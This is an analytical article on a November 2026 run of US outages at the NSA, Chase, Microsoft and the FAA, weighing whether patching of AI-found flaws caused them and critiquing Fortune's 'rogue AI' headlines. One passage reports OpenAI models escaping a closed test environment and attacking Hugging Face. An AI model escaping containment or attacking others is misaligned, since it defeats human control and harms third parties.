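Some members of Congress linked the outages to AI more directly than the administration's witnesses did. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 17 November that they appeared to be "a consequence of how quickly artificial intelligence is changing the cybersecurity landscape". He argued that AI was finding flaws in enormous numbers of systems, and that organisations felt they had to patch them immediately and often all at once, although their systems weren't built for changes at that pace.

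Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, Warner's counterpart on the House Intelligence Committee, was more careful. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, quotes him as saying it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching could make outages more frequent, though he also called the patching vital. His claim is about how often systems will fail in general, so it could be true even if patching played no part in the Microsoft or FAA outages.

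In the Capitol Hill briefings that the Washington Sun reported, industry and government officials said that patching AI-discovered flaws had caused the outages, according to Starks. At the public hearing on 18 November, the administration's witnesses also blamed patching, but they didn't say that AI had found the flaws. Clayton attributed the faster pace to "advancements in compute, and in applications", a phrase that includes neither "AI" nor "SI".

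Warner and Himes hear classified briefings, so they may have known things about the NSA's network, or about the banks, that nobody has published. But they spoke about two weeks before the FAA and L3Harris explained the ground stop in detail, and those explanations don't involve a patch. On the public record, the link to patching looks like this:

- NSA: documented, through Clayton
- Chase: a software release, whose purpose is unknown
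- Microsoft: none, since the bug dates from an update in July
- FAA: none, since the technician was replacing equipment

The administration's phrase "patching and upgrading" does not distinguish the first of these from the last. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, was clearer on 17 November, when he listed "a bad patch" and "a modernization update gone awry" as separate kinds of disruption (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). The ground stop was the second kind, and flaws found by AI would not explain why a technician was fitting a router in El Dorado.

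### Whether the failures were related

Clayton told the House committee that the incidents were "unrelated". Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, disagreed: "The recent tech outages are not coincidences, and they are connected to cybersecurity." He said attacks were increasing rapidly and everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both men thought organisations were patching faster than before, and neither blamed a hidden attacker. They seem to have meant different things by a connection.

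**Coordination** means that someone planned the failures together. Rubio and Clayton mainly wanted to deny this, and they were very probably right. Each of the four operators has attributed its outage to an internal cause, and the FBI found no malicious activity.

**Triggering** means that one failure set off another. This happened within some of the incidents. The fault at Chase held up payments for customers of other banks, which is a reason to count it as one failure rather than four. A router in Arkansas disrupted radar and radio across the country. But there is no sign that any of the main failures triggered the next. Microsoft's customers had their email back before the FAA's network failed, and a bug in Chase's own hardware is enough to explain its failure without the Arkansas router.

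**Common cause** means that one condition made several failures more likely, although nobody coordinated them and none led to another. For example, pipes may burst in four houses on the same street on a freezing night. A plumber who finds four separate cracks may truthfully report that the bursts were unrelated, even though the cold contributed to all of them.

Walkinshaw claimed that the outages had a common cause. In effect, so did the White House when it attributed them all to a national effort to patch and upgrade, so it can't consistently deny every kind of link. Clayton, like CISA, may have meant only that no one event or person connected the failures, and he would have avoided the argument by saying so. Rubio's claim that Microsoft's failure had nothing to do with the FAA's was narrower and is better supported, since a July bug and a badly installed router do seem to have had very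 little in common.

All four outages followed a change, whether a software update, a traffic shift, a router replacement or maintenance. This is weak evidence that they were related, because most outages begin that way. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a handbook by Google's engineers on keeping large systems running, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to a live system. If that share held everywhere, the chance that four unconnected outages would all follow a change would be 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24%.

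Besides faster patching, the outages may also share a seasonal cause. Many companies ban non-urgent changes from around Thanksgiving until the new year, because failures are especially costly then, so their engineers hurry to finish those changes in the first weeks of November. This yearly rush may have contributed at least as much as AI did.

### What the number of failures can show

If failures are independent and happen on average r times a week, the chance of four or more in one week is

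1 − e^(−r) × (1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6)

Suppose, using invented rates, that failures big enough to make national news normally happen once every two weeks, so r is 0.5. The chance of four or more in a given week is then about 0.2%, so such a week should happen about once in 11 years. If a rush of patching has raised the rate to two a week, the chance is about 14%, and such a week should happen about once every seven weeks.

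In the second case, as in the first, no failure triggers another, and an engineer who studied any one of them would find only a local fault. So when CISA examines each incident and finds nothing to connect it with the others, that is good evidence against a coordinated attack but hardly any against a common cause of this kind, which would show up mainly in how often systems fail.

A week with four or more failures is about 80 times as likely if the average is two a week as it is if the average is 0.5. Someone who had given a 10% chance that the rate had risen to two a week, and otherwise expected 0.5, should have been about 90% sure of the rise by 17 November. But this result depends heavily on the ordinary rate, which nobody has measured well. If the ordinary rate is one failure a week, four or more will happen by chance in about 2% of weeks, and the same person should have been a little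 under 50% sure.

The causes that are now public are also weak evidence against patching as the main explanation. If patching had raised the failure rate from 0.5 to two a week, it would have caused three in every four failures. It caused at most two of the four in November, and only one if Chase's release had nothing to do with security. But even if the invented rates were right, patching would cause two or fewer of four failures about a quarter of the time.

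A count over a longer period would be much more informative. Someone could set a threshold in advance, such as any failure that stops a national service for more than three hours, and list every case from before AI began finding flaws in large numbers until well into 2027. For each case, the operator would need to disclose whether a security patch was involved and how the flaw it fixed was found. At two failures a week, the list would grow by about 100 cases a year, enough to distinguish a real increase from one bad week.

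## Fortune's claim that the administration was starting to admit AI's role

Fortune published the boldest interpretation of Mullin's remark at noon on 17 November, the day after the Hannity interview. The headline of the article, by business editor Nick Lichtenberg, treated the remark as the start of an official admission, but the article itself was much more cautious.

### Three headlines for one article

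A news website can give an article one headline at the top of the page, another for links that people share on social media, and a third for browser tabs and search results. Fortune used a different one in each place, and Lichtenberg's text supports some of them much better than others:

| Where it appeared | Fortune's claim | Support in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | The White House is starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets are "under attack from rogue AI" | Mullin contradicts it: he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack |
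| Shared links | The White House is starting to admit that AI is "breaking the internet" | Weak: Mullin passed on a contact's theory |
| Browser tabs and search results | The Homeland Security chief "floats AI as the cause" of the outages | Good |

An attack is an attempt to do harm, but the program in the contact's theory was attempting to repair software. The headline is nearly the opposite of Lichtenberg's own view that Mullin sounded more like the operators, none of whom blamed AI, than like someone describing a rogue superintelligence. At many publications, someone other than the reporter writes the headline, so Lichtenberg may not be responsible for the contradiction.

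Readers in November 2026 had reason to take "rogue AI" literally. In late July, OpenAI had announced that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. California sued OpenAI over such incidents shortly before Fortune's article came out. Someone who had followed that news could easily believe that the White House was admitting to something similar at the banks.

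### The case for Fortune's reading

There is still a reasonable case that Mullin revealed something he didn't mean to. Hannity asked about suspicion and panic, and Mullin brought up AI himself. He had no evidence of an attack that might have prompted this, and he heads the department that includes CISA.

The remark was also awkward for the administration. The president had just renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and wanted the country to lead in it, and the FAA was expanding its own AI tool. Officials seldom volunteer things that make a policy they are supposed to promote look bad, so it is natural to believe one who does. American courts similarly give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest, but they also expect the speaker to know what he is talking about, and Mullin was relaying a contact's guess.

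"Starting to admit" is also a weaker claim than "admits", because it is only a prediction that officials will say more. Rubio and Clayton did say more on the same day as Fortune's article, when both connected AI with the rush to patch.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of today's AI, had argued that morning that a turning point had come. In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Mullin "finally broke ranks" and acknowledged that AI might well have played a part in many of the outages. Lichtenberg repeated the phrase, but it doesn't fit Fortune's headline. If Mullin broke ranks, he was departing from the administration's position, and the White House had not admitted anything.

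It isn't clear that Mullin departed from the administration's position either. When a reporter asked him about AI on 13 November, he said he couldn't rule anything out. Three days later he found one theory about AI plausible. His position had shifted slightly, but he had never denied that AI was involved.

### Marcus's own theory

Marcus suspected AI well before Mullin spoke. On 13 November, before the ground stop, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused Microsoft's outage. That evening, stuck at Newark airport, he responded to the ground stop with *What could possibly go wrong?* (Marcus, 2026), which opened with the news that the FAA had just expanded its AI tool nationwide. Engineers later traced the flood of data to other equipment.

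So he had named AI as a suspect in both failures before either operator had published a full explanation. Someone that quick to suspect AI would probably have agreed with Mullin's contact whether or not the contact was right. His agreement therefore adds little evidence, though his older warnings about AI agents had seemed more credible since July.

In the post of 17 November he listed three ways in which AI was making infrastructure less safe:

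- "Vibe coding", in which people with little experience have AI write programs they don't fully understand, produces code with flaws in it.
- AI agents with unrestricted access to the internet follow instructions poorly and can do a lot of damage.
- Criminals and foreign governments can exploit AI, and for now attackers may have an advantage over defenders.

The first is close to the contact's theory. The FBI and the intelligence agencies had looked for the third in the main outages and not found it. The list omits the best-supported link to AI, which is hurried patches for flaws that AI had found.

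Marcus added that "we don't really know" how much of the trouble was malice and how much was incompetence. His post doesn't separate the two. Alongside the outages, it discusses the break-in at 178 organisations' websites, where hackers had apparently inserted malicious code through a shared supplier, Optimizely. That was an attack, but it isn't evidence about a router in Arkansas or a bank's software release. Marcus also noted that a failure he had listed on X, at the railway company Amtrak, had turned out to be a separate issue. He thought his larger point still held because he had left out Microsoft and the software company Workday. That may be right, but his list lost one case and gained two within a day, which shows how easily people can find more failures once they start looking.

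He was more direct with Fortune. "I doubt we are getting full candor for these incidents," he told Lichtenberg, adding that he doubted anyone had fully investigated them and that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. His doubt is fair, because Microsoft sells AI tools for writing code, and it would hurt the company to say that such a tool had caused its outage. But if a company is hiding something, it could as easily be a skipped test, an upgrade it didn't pay for or a manager who ignored a warning. Distrust of the official explanation is a reason to think each of these causes more likely, as well as AI.

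Marcus acknowledged he couldn't prove his suspicion, but suggested that outside researchers might be able to work out what happened from public logs, as some had with OpenAI's incidents. That approach is more promising when an AI agent attacks another company over the internet, because the attack leaves traces on machines the agent's owner doesn't control. Most records from Microsoft's servers, Chase's software and the FAA's network are private, so an outside researcher would need the operator's help or a subpoena to see them.

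### Perrow's normal accidents

Right after quoting Mullin on the "ripple effect" of changing one thing in a house, Lichtenberg turned to an older explanation. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems have two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, according to *Normal accidents, Risk, and the Man who Saved the World* (2011), a blog post from the software company SAS.

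**Interactive complexity** means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly see. Suppose a washing machine leaks on the fourth floor of a block of flats. The water runs into a junction box that powers the lift and the front door lock, which an electrician connected there for convenience. The leak could then lock residents out, even though no plan of the building shows that this can happen.

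**Tight coupling** means that one event follows another with little time or slack for anyone to step in. If the residents can use a key at the back door and call an electrician in the morning, the coupling is loose and the leak is a nuisance. If the back door depends on the same junction box and an ambulance crew is waiting outside, the coupling is tight.

Testing can't remove all such interactions, because there are too many. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers can test each part thoroughly and still miss the one combination that fails. Adding a safety device doesn't always help, since the device can also interact with the other parts.

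Perrow also saw a dilemma in how to manage these systems. Because they are complex, staff on the spot need the freedom to improvise when something goes wrong that the rulebook doesn't cover. But tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so staff also need strict procedures that they have rehearsed. An organisation can't easily do both, so he concluded that some accidents are unavoidable. He called them "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

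The theory makes good sense of Mullin's ripple effect and explains why an engineer who looked at the repair afterwards might find nothing wrong with it. A house is not a very good example, though, because it is loosely coupled and the FAA's network had much less slack. If the new kitchen is in the way of a pipe, the plumber can come back another day.

The ground stop also fits the complexity half, at least on the contractor's account. AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) attributes the flood to incompatible routers, a fault in the combination and not necessarily in either device. Santi (2026), in *United States*, an economist's blog post subtitled "The outage with no culprit", calls the failure a "normal accident" and describes the router swap as routine work that technicians do thousands of times a year.

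"No culprit" goes too far. By Bedford's account, the technician could have prevented the flood by stopping when the router wouldn't configure itself, which required no special insight into complex systems. Perrow himself distinguished accidents caused by unforeseen interactions from those that start with one failed part and spread predictably. When an organisation calls every failure a normal accident, it implies that nobody should lose a contract over it.

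Perrow was also writing about systems more dangerous than email. *Book Review*, a handout for an Ohio University course, explains that his high-risk systems are those that can kill hundreds of people at once. Unlike an Outlook outage, an air traffic control failure could do that, which is why the FAA stops departures when its network becomes unreliable. The two properties still describe office software quite well, but it is harder to accept that its failures are "unavoidable", because a company can slow down its updates, which is less drastic than closing a reactor.

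We can't use the theory to determine whether AI was involved, because it doesn't depend on what starts the trouble. Morris and colleagues apply Perrow's term to the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, card payments and more than 8 million Windows users. The update explains that outage without AI. FAI applies the same term to the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Since the term fits failures with and without AI, applying it to the November outages doesn't make AI involvement more or less likely.

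More precisely, the contact's theory is that a program that rewrites code could create interactions nobody has mapped, and could tighten the coupling by working faster than people can check. AI could also do the reverse, by reading an entire system and warning an engineer that two seemingly unrelated parts depend on the same component. Adam Segal's version of the problem depends even less on AI. *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives his revised Silicon Valley motto, "move fast and fix things", with the warning that people still break things inadvertently.

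### Whether anyone admitted it

The administration admits something only if the speaker represents it and believes the claim, and if the administration had previously denied the claim or kept quiet about it. The word "admitted" also presents the claim as true. A newspaper that reports that a man "admitted" a theft is telling its readers that he did it, whereas "said" or "suggested" leaves the matter open. Fortune therefore asserted in its headlines both that AI was to blame and that officials had begun to say so.

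These are the main official statements and actions from 14 to 22 November, with the role each gave to AI:

| Date | Official | Role given to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Bedford and Duffy | None in the ground stop |
| 16 November | Mullin | An unnamed contact blames AI, and this "kind of makes sense" |
| 17 November | Mullin | The contact's theory does not cover the ground stop |
| 17 November | Rubio | Fear of hackers with AI speeds up patching, which may contribute |
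| 17 November | Clayton | AI finds flaws faster, and patching causes outages |
| 18 November | Clayton, to Congress | "Advancements in compute" speed up patching |
| 19 November | The White House | None; it names a new cyber director |
| 22 November | Clayton | Updates to AI models and computing will cause more disruption |

Mullin meets the first condition only in part. A cabinet secretary on national television normally speaks for the government, but Stan reported two days later that other officials had not backed Mullin's idea, and the White House's 18 November release used the remarks of Clayton and Rubio. He doesn't meet the second, because finding a theory plausible isn't the same as believing it. On the third, Bedford had denied that AI was involved in the ground stop, but Mullin withdrew his theory about that failure within a day. Officials had mostly said nothing about whether AI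 was involved in the Microsoft and bank outages, so a firm statement from Mullin would have been news, but he didn't make one.

Clayton does better on the first two conditions, because he spoke for the administration and was confident that patching was the cause. But his wording about AI became vaguer when he testified to a committee. Matishak took the witnesses on 18 November to be blaming "emerging AI capabilities" among other things, while Starks, reporting on the same hearing, noted that they had not said that AI found the flaws. It is hard to call testimony an admission about AI when two specialist reporters understood it so differently. Clayton was more open about the public's suspicions. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, quote him telling the committee that the timing should raise questions and that Americans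 "should ask us these questions".

The third condition is a problem for Clayton's case too. The White House had opened a clearinghouse for AI-found flaws in July, so it had never hidden that AI was finding them. The new information in November was that fixing the flaws could interrupt services people relied on. Clayton called this good news, whereas "admitting" something usually implies that it is unwelcome.

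AP's *White House replaces Sean Cairncross as national cyber director amid widespread outages* (2026) reports that the White House replaced Cairncross after a run of failures that had "unnerved many Americans", but replacing him is not the same as saying that AI played a role.

The best candidate for an admission came in private briefings to Congress, which the Washington Sun reported. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, names the NSA among those who blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. If the report is right, the NSA meets all three conditions for its own network. It is part of the executive branch, it gave Congress the explanation as fact, and its public statement had mentioned only scheduled maintenance. But nobody outside the briefings can check the wording, and this is still an admission about patches.

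### Flaws that AI finds and failures that AI causes

That difference matters more than whether "admit" was the right verb, because it determines the remedy. If patches for AI-found flaws broke the systems, the patches need better testing and more staff to install them. If AI systems themselves failed or attacked, the remedy is to keep AI programs away from live systems, or at least to have a person approve each change.

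It is also much easier politically for an administration that promotes AI to say that AI is good at finding flaws than to say that AI had stopped people from using their bank accounts. Only Mullin came close to saying the second, and he was using another man's words.

Only Clayton's ambiguous remark of 22 November, which Parks summarised, might change this. If he meant that updating AI models would itself break things, he was the first senior official to suggest in his own voice that AI systems could cause outages, and Fortune's "starting to" would be better supported than it was on the 17th. But he was predicting future disruption, and the summary is too short to rule out that he meant the patching again.

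### Fortune's second article and the White House release

Fortune backed away from its headline less than four hours after the first article. In *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the FAA had switched off its new routers and gone back to Cisco models about 25 years old. "Floated" is a much fairer verb than "admit". He wrote that the FAA's move "points at hardware". This was a little early, since the agency said the same day that it hadn't found the root cause, but later explanations have mostly proved him right.

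The first article had correctly explained "SI" as the administration's term for AI, but the second said Mullin "meant superintelligence", which is the researchers' term. The second article also still attributed the contact's theory to "the Trump administration".

It quoted Delta Air Lines' chief executive, Ed Bastian, who blamed the ground stop on faulty equipment and human error and saw no evidence of an "AI trigger". Bastian doesn't run the FAA's network, so he was not the best source on the cause. But he had said this to Fortune at its conference in Detroit on Monday, a day before Fortune told its readers that rogue AI was attacking their airline tickets. The first article still had its "rogue AI" headline on 20 November.

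The White House published its release the morning after both articles. According to its summary, the administration sees no indication of a "malign actor" behind the outages. Most people would count an AI program that attacks bank accounts as a malign actor, so this contradicts Fortune's most alarming headline. The summary doesn't address the possibility Mullin's contact had suggested, that AI had broken something by accident.
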